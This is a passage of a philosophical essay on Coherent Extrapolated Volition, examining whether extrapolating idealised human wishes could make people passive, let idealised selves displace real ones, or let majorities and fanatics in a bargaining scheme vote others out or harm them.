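A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggests another way to preserve the recoil. The AI would ask idealised selves what their earlier, slower and less informed selves should want, rather than what they want now. The commenter compares this with recommending a film that you enjoyed but have no wish to see again. A self that has grown content with ease could recognise that the person it came from would hate such a life or be damaged by it, and advise against it. This is an improvement because it makes the present person's character relevant to the answer. But people who love a way of life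 tend to recommend it, so the idealised self would have to remember what was good about the effort it no longer misses.

The AI also can't reject every future that horrifies people today. Yudkowsky thinks something about even a very good future is guaranteed to horrify us, so this rule would exclude every good future as well as the bad ones.

Under Yudkowsky's early rules on influence, a distant self's enthusiasm for passivity would still have little force against the disgust of people alive today. But people can usually reach comfort through a series of wishes they readily agree to, first for less drudgery, then for less illness, then for less worry. Unlike a single incomprehensible instruction from a distant self, each of these wishes is at short distance, where the rules are weakest. And since he demoted the rules, they might not apply at all.

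People's recoil from a life of passive comfort makes extrapolation less likely to endorse one, but doesn't rule it out. That recoil is most reliable if the AI consults it before comfort has changed either the living person or the AI's model of them.

### Would comfort take away the capacity to choose?

Even if idealised selves want a good deal of ease, the AI still has to decide how much to provide. Yudkowsky guesses that people would prefer an AI that gives civilisation emergency first aid but does not "do humanity's work on our behalf". In the pleasant future he sketches, the AI sets a small number of background rules, which work like laws of nature, and leaves people to decide the details of their own lives. People can learn the rules in a reasonable time and use them to shape their world. One of today's background rules, which he would like to see replaced, is that everyone ages, weakens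 and dies.

If he is right, the chain stops at this step, because first aid doesn't make anyone passive. But this is a guess about what people would want, and he deliberately leaves it out of the initial dynamic.

He also sees a danger in letting the AI do people's moral thinking. People who got into the habit of asking their extrapolated volition for answers might one day be told, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." The AI extrapolates how people work things out, so it needs people who still do that. He therefore wants it to help without arguing with humanity or even displaying its reasoning. This silence would stop people from copying the AI's answers, but it would not give them problems to work on. If the AI quietly fixes everything that goes wrong, people get less practice in fixing things, and they may not notice.

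#### How quickly could people lose it?

Sotala gives the most detailed account of how capacities disappear once they are no longer needed. He starts with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything else except replicate. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 nucleotide bases to 220, because shorter strands copied themselves faster. He also cites fish in dark caves, which lose their sight over a few thousand years.

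He then describes a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people buy mental abilities as services. Instead of learning arithmetic, they buy it from a company by the minute, and they hire a language module to find the right words. Eventually an executive module examines their goals and manages their lives. People cut away one part of their minds after another until no conscious experience is left.

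The biological examples give less support than they seem to for the idea that people would lose their capacities under CEV. Spiegelman's RNA and the cave fish changed over generations because some individuals left more copies or offspring than others. No individual fish lost its eyes that way. The people alive when CEV starts could lose their capacities only through disuse or by editing their own brains, and Sotala offers arguments but no measurements for those routes. Selection also needs competition. In Sotala's account, people who strip down their minds outcompete those who refuse, but an AI powerful enough to run CEV could prevent that competition. Sotala doubts that Bostrom's proposal for a single authority that controls evolution would work, but anyone discussing CEV has already assumed an AI with roughly that much power.

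Signs of delegation are easy to find today. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over work that used to need them, without any AI seizing power. This makes it more plausible that people could hand over decisions without making one large decision to do so. However, the argument is about institutions, incentives, and present behaviour and where it may lead, not about what people would want if they were better informed.

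In CEV's terms, such behaviour reflects people's decisions, which may differ from their volition. A tired employee may choose to let a chatbot write every letter, yet be dismayed to learn how badly he now writes without help. Even overwhelming evidence that people delegate would therefore support only the step from comfort to lost capacities, not the step from what people choose to what their extrapolated volition would want. It could even count against the second step if the people who delegated most regretted it most.

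People who have become comfortable are unlikely to ask for their old lives back. The status quo bias that now makes people refuse the machine would then incline them to stay in it. When De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their whole lives had been an illusion, half of them still wouldn't leave for Monaco. If the AI consulted real people after twenty years of its care, it should expect them to be similarly attached to the arrangements it had made, and it could easily mistake that attachment for a considered judgement.

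### Would there be nothing left to serve?

A man who has not made a decision for ten years would still prefer warmth to cold, object to pain, and want tomorrow to resemble today. An AI that extrapolates his mind would find only a few wishes in it.

Yudkowsky extends his point about infants to people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. If their volitions were extrapolated on their own, they might lack "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued" as everyone else understands rescue. He worries that the AI would follow a very simple volition too literally, not that such people have no volition. The AI would still count passive people among the humans it serves, but it would serve them badly by giving them more of the same comfort indefinitely, which is close to Williamson's ending.

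If the AI extrapolates humanity as a whole, the other 95% can want the patient to recover even when the patient cannot. The same should work for people who have sunk into comfort, as long as enough others have not. If comfort reaches nearly everyone, those who are still active may be too few to determine the outcome, and the passive majority may not think they need rescuing.

Even then, the AI would not conclude that no humans were left unless it was looking for more than wishes. The idealised selves could have adopted a definition of "human" that requires self-direction, as in the ten-person example. Or the AI could have interpreted "human volition" from the start as the kind of wish that comes with reasons and second thoughts, which passive people no longer produce. Neither follows from a wish for comfort, and idealised selves who valued ease highly would have little motive to choose a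 definition that excluded people for enjoying it. The danger is greater if they admired self-direction in principle but wanted comfort in practice, as is common today.

Özkural objects that arguments for AI catastrophe combine many weak assumptions, so the conclusion is very improbable even when each assumption sounds reasonable. The objection applies to this five-step chain. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These figures are invented, and the steps aren't equally likely, as the calculation assumes. A strong enough taste for ease would make the first four steps more likely to occur together: idealised selves would be more inclined to approve of comfort, the AI would provide more of it, and people would have less reason to exercise the abilities it replaced. But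 that taste wouldn't make the AI more likely to stop counting them as human. Humanity is therefore considerably more likely to become comfortable and passive while the AI still serves it than to reach a point where the AI stops serving it because of comfort alone.

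## Does an idealised self still speak for the person it was made from?

An AI could also stop serving a person who hasn't become passive or changed in any other way. Suppose it builds a model of an improved Fred and consults it. It may come to treat the model as the party it works for, and the living Fred as only a rough draft. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise the later Freds who could write an AI's code, and leaves the question open. He adds that Freds from different possible futures would probably write different AIs, and that extrapolating far enough may produce something too powerful and alien for the present person to comprehend.

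In the essay, idealised selves supply wishes. The definition doesn't make them beneficiaries, but they could take that role from the real people in at least two ways. The idealised selves might want the world arranged for beings like themselves, in which case the AI would follow CEV to the letter while serving somebody else. Or the AI might take "what Fred wants" to refer to its model of an idealised Fred, and start meeting the model's needs as well as acting on its opinions. In both cases, much depends on whether an idealised Fred has any authority to speak for the real one. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

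### Why consult an improved self?

The idea behind the diamond case, that people's good lies in what they would want if they knew the facts, is older than CEV. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces it from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls to Peter Railton in 1986, and illustrates it with a man about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls such views "Ideal Advisor" accounts. On these accounts, a person's good is whatever that person would want for himself or herself if he or she could see past a limited perspective to all the lives he or she could lead.

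Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind these views, that a person's good has to be connected with what moves that person and that our motives improve when we are well informed. CEV relies on both, but they can conflict, because the more Fred learns, the further his motives may move from the ones he has now.

The best defence of idealisation also suggests its limits. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that information matters because it shows people what their options would be like. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it. In a careful ice cream test, the taster cleans their palate between flavours, and the testers vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste affects the first one. In each case the person still judges by their own taste, and idealisation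 removes whatever interferes with it. This supports "knew more" and perhaps "thought faster". It gives much less support to changing Fred's character, which would be like altering the taster's palate, because the testers would then learn somebody else's favourite flavour.

Sobel was answering David Enoch, who doubts that people who ground value in desires are justified in idealising those desires. Enoch compares idealising to replacing a watch's battery, which we do because we want the watch to track the time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery.

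CEV's defenders face a similar choice. Muehlhauser and Williamson treat it as a way for the AI to find out what is valuable for a person, which must be reasonably accurate but need not be perfect. If they are right, and an idealised Fred recommends disposing of Fred, the extrapolation may be faulty and the AI has reason to look for the error. But the Arbital article also presents a theory of ethics in which "right", for a given person at a given time, just means what the extrapolation of that person's brain would want. Under that theory, only a better extrapolation could show that the idealised self is wrong.

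### An adviser who cares about different things

Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, and that full information can break this connection. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser, a fully informed version of herself, has to empathise with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable she makes them. The woman has no empathy, so the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would.

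If some knowledge requires feelings that Fred lacks, the AI can give his idealised self that knowledge only by giving it those feelings too, whether or not Fred ever wished to have them. The "knew more" clause would then change his character, and not just add to his knowledge as the diamond case suggests.

The intuition in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* is that the goals by which we judge how well someone's life has gone must not be completely alien to that person's own. Fred's change of heart about Steve meets this condition because he already hoped to hate nobody. The tactless woman's case is harder because she has no wish to be empathetic. Norlin thinks whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted for them is an empirical question. Most probably would in ordinary matters, just as they listen to a doctor who knows more than they do.

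An idealised self might lose its concern for the person it was made from, whereas patients usually assume that their doctor is on their side. Fred cares about himself partly because he is Fred. A self that understands every human life equally well might care about him only as one person among billions.

### Could one mind judge every life?

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser makes sense. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes the same, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. Normal people must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin concludes that Rosati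 shows such a being to be very hard to imagine, but not impossible.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already called the approach unworkable, for reasons that Muehlhauser and Williamson set out. People's outlooks change, so a fully informed Fred at 30 may disagree with a fully informed Fred at 70, and any rule for choosing between them looks arbitrary. Sobel also holds that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave us unable to experience another without bias. So the idealised adviser would have to live a life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different standpoint may be little like having lived it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limits idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity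 to value".

These problems are serious for a theory that has to define a person's good in every case, but less serious for an AI. In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post, gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it depends on the judge never making a mistake. But any way of judging lives will sometimes go wrong, so the argument would rule out all of them. CEV can tolerate some error, though a mistake about whether to keep the original people would be hard to reverse.

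Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Fred, extrapolated from different times in his life and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. No single version would need to live every life or forget any. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that members might misjudge lives they had never lived, and that if most of Fred's possible lives would drive him insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament could be insane.

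They also mention that accurate simulations might be beings we have responsibilities to. This matters for replacement because, if the simulated Freds can suffer and hope, the AI has a reason to serve them that has nothing to do with the living Fred. The living Fred has no seat, because every member is an extrapolated version of him.

In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a commenter called Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, says that the AI's model should be abstract so that it doesn't create people by accident. He also doubts that having lived a life makes someone the right judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, and he doesn't want his extrapolated volition to count that as a reason to give him any. He would prefer an extrapolation that shows "how my current values judge future experiences". The AI would then go by Fred's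 present values. In the case of Steve, it would rely on what Fred already believes about hatred and wouldn't need the gentler Fred's horror as evidence. The commenter concedes that this mostly moves the problem, since someone still has to say how those values apply to experiences Fred has never had.

Sobel later softened his position. In a review of Sobel's 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble describes a postscript in which Sobel considers simpler methods. One compares possible lives two at a time. Another measures how far a single life satisfies the preferences of the person living it, perhaps as a percentage such as 74%. Bramble is unconvinced, because he thinks people's preferences about their own lives carry little authority if they know little about the alternatives. The percentage method at least keeps the living person as the standard, so no idealised version could displace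 them. But it would give a very high score to someone whose comfortable life had left them with only a few easily satisfied wishes.

### Better off dead

Sobel's last objection is that the idealised Fred, if he existed, might think the actual Fred would be better off dead. The idealised Fred has known a far richer existence, so he could see Fred's life as we might see our own after an accident that left us with severe brain damage. He might judge it by how far it falls short of his own life and overlook how good it still is. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes good for a person, but he objects that the idealised self would be biased against ordinary lives.

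Muehlhauser and Williamson think Sobel's argument applies equally to CEV, and they can't say how a parliament would deal with it. gwern dismisses it as one of Sobel's weaker arguments because it assumes an ideal judge would be as prone to contempt as a human.

The commenter who calls himself Eliezer attributes the bias to a quirk of human judgement, in which a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Imagine a scale on which 0 is no better than being dead, Fred's life scores 60 and the idealised life scores 100. An idealised self that treats the 40-point gap as a loss, and counts losses double, will rate a return to Fred's life at −80. If it instead asks how good the life is for Fred, it will rate it at 60, which removes the case for death. He argues that the AI would have to make this correction anyway, because judging by gains and losses leads people into contradictory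 preferences. The AI would also give the corrected self an accurate model of the real Fred, so that it didn't mistake its own reactions for his.

Another commenter objects that death would be strange advice, because whoever could create the idealised self could use the same process to raise the real Fred to its level. This is a good reply to the recommendation of death, but if little of Fred survives the improvement, it would amount to replacing him.

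The correction also leaves 100 higher than 60. If there weren't enough resources for both lives, an idealised self with no contempt for Fred could still prefer to give them to a being like itself, which would do Fred no good. Its choice would depend on whether it was looking for what is best for Fred or for the best world.

The AI would not act on one idealised self's low opinion of its original, because CEV requires wishes to cohere across humanity. But Sobel's bias comes from the idealisation, so it could affect every idealised self in the same way, and their agreement would then offer no reassurance. Still, idealised selves would know exactly how much their originals enjoy being alive, so a widespread wish for the originals' deaths is improbable, and indifference seems a more likely danger than contempt.

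### Sixty-nine small steps

Fred could become someone indifferent to the original Fred through a series of small changes. He starts out wanting to hate nobody. Once he is free of hatred, he notices that he favours his family over strangers, and wants to be fairer. The fairer Fred sees no good reason to favour humans over other minds that can think and feel. The next Fred stops preferring minds that already exist to minds that could exist instead. The last Fred is content for the AI to make better minds out of whatever keeps the first one alive. Each Fred approves of the next, but the first is never asked whether he approves of the last. Stuart Armstrong describes a similar chain in *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to Death*, the post on which Yudkowsky commented about the first forbidden transition.

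Approval doesn't carry along a chain, and neither does resemblance. If each step keeps 99% of the resemblance and the losses compound, the share left after *n* steps is

R(n) = 0.99ⁿ.

If each step of idealisation keeps 99% of the remaining resemblance to the original person, the resemblance falls to 50.5% after 68 steps, just below half after 69, and under 10% by step 230. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit for measuring how much one person resembles another.

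Real change doesn't have to compound like this. People sometimes return to views they gave up when they were younger. The steps could also shrink. If the first removes 1% of the resemblance and each later one removes half as much as the one before, the total loss never reaches 2%, however many steps there are. CEV requires the extrapolation to converge, but that doesn't guarantee a small loss, because a process can settle far from its starting point. If every step removes 1% of the remaining resemblance and the changes stop at step 200, the extrapolation has converged on a self that keeps only 13% of the original resemblance.

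The AI would detect some kinds of drift. If Fred's possible futures diverged, his volition would show a large spread, and the AI should then hold back. But if they all drifted in the same direction, there would be no large spread to warn the AI.

Yudkowsky's measure of distance ought to help here, but its two parts can conflict in a long chain, since every step may be firm even though the first Fred finds the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky doesn't say which part should then take priority. The measure can also change with people's habits. He rates Fred's change of heart about Steve as medium-distance, but suspects that people who routinely modified themselves would consider it short-distance. An AI that made self-modification common would therefore make its own extrapolations seem less distant.

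### Asking what the adviser wants for Fred

Railton's version of the theory prevents one simple way an idealised self could replace the real person. Suppose Fred wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. A fully informed Fred already knows, so he has no desire to look it up, and an AI that copied his desires would not help the real Fred find out. Railton therefore identifies a person's good with what his fully informed self "would want himself to want" on considering his actual situation. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* describes a similar approach by Sobel, who bases a person's reasons on what their idealised self would advise them to do, since some of those reasons exist only because the person is not ideal.

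An idealised Fred who has outgrown food, sleep and company would not want any of them, so an AI that served him directly could let the real Fred starve. Under Railton's version, the idealised Fred has to take into account that the real Fred still needs to eat.

The definition of CEV doesn't clearly call for Railton's version. "Our wish if we knew more" could mean what our idealised selves would want in their own position or what they would want for us in ours. Even if the AI asks the second question, the idealised self needs some reason to care about the answer. Railton requires this adviser to be informed and rational, but neither quality guarantees affection for a less capable person. Sobel's worry about death already concerns what the idealised self would advise, so Railton's version doesn't remove it. An adviser who does care about Fred may also sincerely advise him to become as much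 like the adviser as he can.

### Stopping at what Fred could learn

Rosati's arguments apply to advisers who know everything about a person's options. Norlin points out that Rosati might accept a theory in which full information meant everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. The tactless woman's adviser would then know that her remarks hurt people, since the woman could find that out, but wouldn't gain empathy that the woman is incapable of.

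For most of the history of philosophy, what a person could learn set a fairly firm limit on their idealised self, but that limit is much less firm if a superintelligence is the teacher. With its help, Fred could become the AI programmer whom today's Fred might not recognise. To rule out that version of Fred, we would have to restrict him to what he could learn without the AI's help. Loeb objects to a similar restriction, to the science of the person's own day, because it would make the person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. Such a restriction would also defeat much of the purpose of CEV, since ancient Greeks who learned only what ancient Greece could teach them might still want glorious deaths in battle.

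Murphy rejects any appeal to hypothetical selves and ties a person's good to their actual desires. On this view, no idealised self could take anyone's place, but the theory needs another way to deal with the case of the glass of bleach.

### Growth without replacement

A woman of 50 has different knowledge, loves and fears from the girl she was at 10, yet nobody thinks she has replaced the girl. The idealised Fred may likewise be the same Fred at a later stage. Beaulieu (1997) supports this view in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, which defends the authority of informed selves. Rosati complains that full-information theories identify a person with her present system of motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with it. Beaulieu replies that we should count her ideals as part of that system. A change that brings her closer to her ideals then comes from her,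 even if it overturns much of what she now wants.

This explains why most readers accept what the AI does with Fred's hatred of Steve. It is less helpful for a long chain of changes. The first few may fit ideals Fred holds today, but the later ones fit ideals he acquired along the way, which he might have rejected at the start.

The comparison with growing up is also imperfect, because when a girl grows up, no ten-year-old stays behind with interests of her own. When the AI extrapolates Fred, only a model of him grows, and Fred is still on his island with the wants he had before. He hasn't become his idealised self, though it may accurately show what he would become. The AI could offer him the same growth and let him choose. If he refuses, he remains the person his idealised self has outgrown, and the AI can't decide which of them to obey just from the fact that they would have been the same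 man.

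## Could a majority of extrapolated people vote others out of humanity?

In the cases so far, people lose their place without anyone intending it. CEV could also exclude people deliberately, because nothing in its definition prevents the idealised selves from deciding that some living people no longer count.

### How one round chooses the voters of the next

The idealised selves would vote others out through renormalisation, the step in which Yudkowsky lets them replace the first procedure. If the replacement draws on anyone's mind, they have to specify whose, even if they only keep the existing list.

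If a majority can define citizenship to include chimpanzees, as in his example, it can also define it to exclude some humans.

Adding others to the extrapolation base, even out of generosity, could end badly for the original population. Arbital favours leaving animals out of the first base partly because their extrapolated volitions might outvote ours and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors. Idealised humans could later choose to take a similar risk. Suppose eight billion people admit minds that run on computers, and those minds copy themselves until there are 100 billion. The original eight billion would then have about 7% of the votes, and a majority that didn't exist when the process began could remove them.

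The reasons for counting everyone at the start also weaken once the AI is running. Arbital's case for including all living people is partly political, since anyone left out might oppose the project or fight over it. The case is also partly moral, since ignoring powerless people, such as young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, would be a rotten thing to do. By the second round, the political reason is gone because the AI no longer needs anyone's support, and the moral reason protects people only if the idealised selves accept it.

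As in the ten-person example, people who lose their vote can't restore it themselves. Yudkowsky is wary of such one-way steps, but he applies that caution to programmers and leaves the idealised selves free to take them.

### The 80% and the 20%

Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20% of humanity were nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80%, whom he calls bastards, wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might adopt cruel rules that harm only others. In his example, a rule lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Of the six billion voters, the rule disadvantages only the 20% who care about fairness, so it passes. The 80% might then rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, or ensure that the 20% grow up as selfish as they are. Yudkowsky writes that "this is a real possibility" as he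 understands CEV.

He doesn't explain why a majority that is already winning would bother to remove the losers, but CEV gives the majority a motive. The AI acts only where people's wishes cohere, which protects minorities but also means that a fifth of humanity that objects strongly could hold up many of the majority's plans. Once the objectors have gone or changed their minds, the AI can do more of what everyone else wants.

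Yudkowsky doubts that most people are like this. He thinks the wish to be a better person is found in every culture, though he calls his intuition worthless as evidence. His better argument is that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out because they want opposite things, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. An AI that acts on what coheres should therefore pick up much more of the love than of the hatred.

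This is persuasive when two groups of similar size hate each other. It fails for a small group that nearly everyone dislikes, because those dislikes have the same target and add up just as love does. Extrapolation may remove any dislike that rests on a mistake. It may do less about the 80%, who don't need to hate the people their rules would hurt and are simply indifferent to them, because a well-informed person can still be indifferent.

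Yudkowsky refuses to rule this out by writing rights into the first version. If the programmers found that CEV was leading to a terrible outcome, he would let them stop it and extrapolate someone else instead. He suggests an idealised generic human, perhaps made more altruistic, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Either might protect the kind 20% from the rest, but only by removing every living person from the extrapolation base.

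### Strength counts as well as numbers

Yudkowsky says coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote", but when he discusses who should belong to humanity, he speaks of majorities deciding. If strength of feeling counts when people vote on membership, 80% of people might not be enough to expel the other 20%.

He gives no formula for how a firm 10% could outweigh a muddled 60%, but a crude one would score each person's wish from 0 to 1 for strength and clarity, then add up the scores on each side. If the muddled people score 0.1 each and the firm ones score 1, then out of every hundred people, the 60 muddled ones total 6 points and the 10 firm ones total 10.

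Now suppose that 80% want to expel the other 20%, who all object as strongly as they can. In every 100 people, the 20 objectors have 20 points, so the other 80 win if they average more than 0.25. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block a proposal than to pass one. If objections count double, the 80 have to average more than 0.5, which gives a group of this size some protection. A group of 1% gets very little, because even a doubled objection gives it only 2 points, and the other 99 can beat that with an average of just over 0.02.

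Weighting preferences by strength can also help a minority expel people. Suppose 10% of humanity firmly want to remove a group that makes up 1%, the group firmly objects, 60% would vaguely prefer to keep it, and the rest have no opinion. If each percent of humanity gets 1 point for a firm preference and 0.1 for a vague one, the expulsion passes by 10 points to 7, although about six times as many people oppose it as support it. The opponents would win with 14 points if objections counted double, but Yudkowsky had already made that rule optional.

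A different method would give more weight to wiser and kinder people. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He adds that a majority of extrapolated volitions would still have to decide how to judge wisdom, so the weighting wouldn't protect a minority with an unusual idea of wisdom.

### Infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease

People whose minds are undeveloped or damaged have the least power to object. Yudkowsky would extrapolate humanity collectively partly so that others could want rescue for infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want it for themselves.

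Some people might prefer not to intervene. Yudkowsky imagines a thirty-second-century civilisation that tells us to let such minds go their own way, and people who would give every infant a private universe on principle. He calls this "following philosophy off a cliff". But his case for a collective procedure doesn't depend on his being right about infants, because the majority can still decide that he was wrong and leave them alone.

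He discusses the three groups together, but they differ in whether they had earlier wishes about their treatment. Someone with Alzheimer's disease was once a healthy adult and probably had views about being treated for it, as did someone who suffers a brain injury at forty. The majority can therefore claim that these people wanted to be restored. An infant has no earlier wishes to appeal to, so the adults who make it into an adult are deciding on its behalf, as parents do now.

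The majority could deal with all these cases by requiring every mind to reach some minimum state, as in Yudkowsky's example of a child who must grow up before choosing what to become. But this would also let whoever sets the standard reshape anyone who falls short of it. The 80% who make the 20% grow up selfish use this same power, but choose a standard that suits themselves.

Asking people afterwards wouldn't distinguish rescue from conversion, because the converted 20% would be as content with the change as recovered patients are. Asking beforehand works better, since the 20% would refuse, while most people would probably agree in advance to treatment for dementia. But infants can't consent, so a rule that always required prior consent would leave them as they were.

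Yudkowsky accepts that people will sometimes have to act on others without their consent. He once believed nobody should ever do so, even slightly. By 2004 he was no longer sure, because he thought ruling it out would destroy much of human nature, including parts worth keeping.

### Arbital's "selfish bastards"

Arbital also considers a larger unkind majority, in which 90% of humanity's idealised selves would keep rights for themselves but make it legal to create artificial people and hurt or enslave them. In this scenario, the people who built the AI, and those who chose not to oppose it, happen to be in the 10% who find this appalling.

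In many disputes, CEV should protect a minority that cares enough. In Arbital's example, few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence was providing for everyone, so even a small group that strongly opposed the practice should be able to prevent it. This protection fails in the case of the selfish bastards, where the 90% are assumed to enjoy being god-emperors so much that their wishes outweigh even a strong objection.

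The assumption also undermines the builders' reasons for sharing control. They wanted to be fair to everyone, but being fair to the 90% would now mean being unfair to the artificial people. They also hoped to defer to a judgement wiser than their own, but even their own idealised selves reject that judgement. Arbital's remedy is to have the contributors' own extrapolated volition check the result, and to use a fallback if it fails.

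The kind 10% remain in the extrapolation base but are outvoted. The artificial people were never in it, because the base contains only humans who were alive at the start. Beings created later get a vote only if the existing voters give them one, and the majority would rather own them.

### Bargaining against a lottery

To settle disagreements, Arbital borrows Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The version described earlier gave seats to many possible versions of one person, but here everyone on Earth has a delegate. The delegates bargain over what the AI should do as if it would pick one of them at random to dictate the result, though it actually counts their votes. This pretence helps minorities, because a 51% majority certain of winning would have no reason to offer the other 49% anything.

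Letting delegates bargain over their votes helps some minorities far too much, as Thomas Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They aren't bluffing, because they sincerely believe heretics deserve it. As long as their delegates vote for the maximum punishment, everyone has to bargain as though it might happen. So the heretics' delegates agree to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics' delegates stop voting for the maximum one.

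The lesser punishment can still be monstrous, because it only has to be much better than the worst thing a superintelligence could devise. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares deeply about them, and torments them for a million billion years.

Yudkowsky's version of the arithmetic, in a note added to Arbital in 2023, is simpler. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth

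0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

to everyone else. That is worse than nothing, so they would concede almost anything to avoid it, including control of all the resources in the future.

More generally, if a share *p* of people are fanatics and hell is *k* times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *pk* to the others. The table gives its value for several values of *p* and *k*.

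| How many times as bad hell is | 0.1% are fanatics | 1% are fanatics | 10% are fanatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.899 | −0.01 | −9.10 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | −9.01 | −99.10 |

A reader who commented on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argues that true fanatics are rare, so their votes would have little influence. But the table shows that if fanatics are ten times rarer, a hell about ten times worse restores their bargaining power, and a superintelligence would be good at inventing worse hells. The reader also suggests, less confidently, that future minds might feel happiness as intensely as suffering. That would put everyone in the top row of the table, where fanatics have little to bargain with. However, the delegates bargain for today's humans, whose worst suffering is probably far more intense than their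 greatest happiness.

The reader also guesses that nobody would remain a fanatic after proper reflection. This may be true of people who want eternal torture, but Cederborg describes a milder case in which someone wants everyone else punished and will drop the demand in return for extra resources. The harsher the punishment he wants, the more resources the others must give him, so the person most determined to hurt others gains the most under the rule. Another reader notes that the problem could arise among five people dividing cake and spankings if one were a sadist.

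If the programmers excluded fanatics from the start, they would be voting people out of humanity before the process had begun. Another commenter objects that a well-designed CEV wouldn't reward threats. But the fanatics aren't making a threat in the usual sense. People who threaten harm would usually prefer not to carry it out, whereas the fanatics would punish heretics even if they gained nothing by it.

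Cederborg warns that if we simply dropped the lottery, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else, which would bring back the problem of the 80% and the 20%. It might be safer for the AI to do nothing if the delegates can't all agree. Everyone else would then start from 0 instead of −0.01 and wouldn't need to make concessions to anyone. The fanatics couldn't get hell, though they could still block heaven.

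In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky agrees that Cederborg has given more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV. He is conceding a flaw in the random-dictator lottery, which doesn't appear in the 2004 essay, and he doesn't say that every form of CEV shares it.

### Harmed while still counted

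Cederborg assumes that each heretic has a delegate who represents them perfectly, so none of them has been excluded. The delegates vote for the heretics' punishment because the alternative is worse. An auditor who checked only whether the AI was consulting everyone would find nothing wrong. By contrast, if the majority disenfranchises the 20% in Yudkowsky's essay, they lose their vote but may still be treated well, like the six passive people.

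Guaranteeing people either their votes or their safety therefore does not guarantee the other. But losing one can lead to losing the other. In Cederborg's version of the parliament, the delegates hold a single vote on which AI should replace the first one, so their bargain can also cover who counts from then on. The fanatics would have good reason to demand that the heretics lose their votes, because the heretics might otherwise try to reopen the deal. The heretics' delegates might well agree, since a future vote matters little compared with what they are trying to escape.

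Cederborg also describes a version in which half the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics spare them in return for their conversion and their votes, and the AI punishes the other half. The people who vote for this are mostly frightened rather than cruel, so an overwhelmingly decent population could still produce a majority that votes to sacrifice other people.

### A say over wishes about oneself

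Cederborg proposes that the AI count a wish about a particular person only if the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics meets neither condition, so they would have nothing to bargain with.

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky answers at the end of the 2004 essay, wanted something similar. He worried that CEV could coerce individuals, and thought that people who believed in an inalienable right should have power, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky replied that this would mean building in an individual procedure from the start. Cederborg's rule doesn't go as far, because the AI could still extrapolate everybody together and would filter out only certain wishes about particular people.

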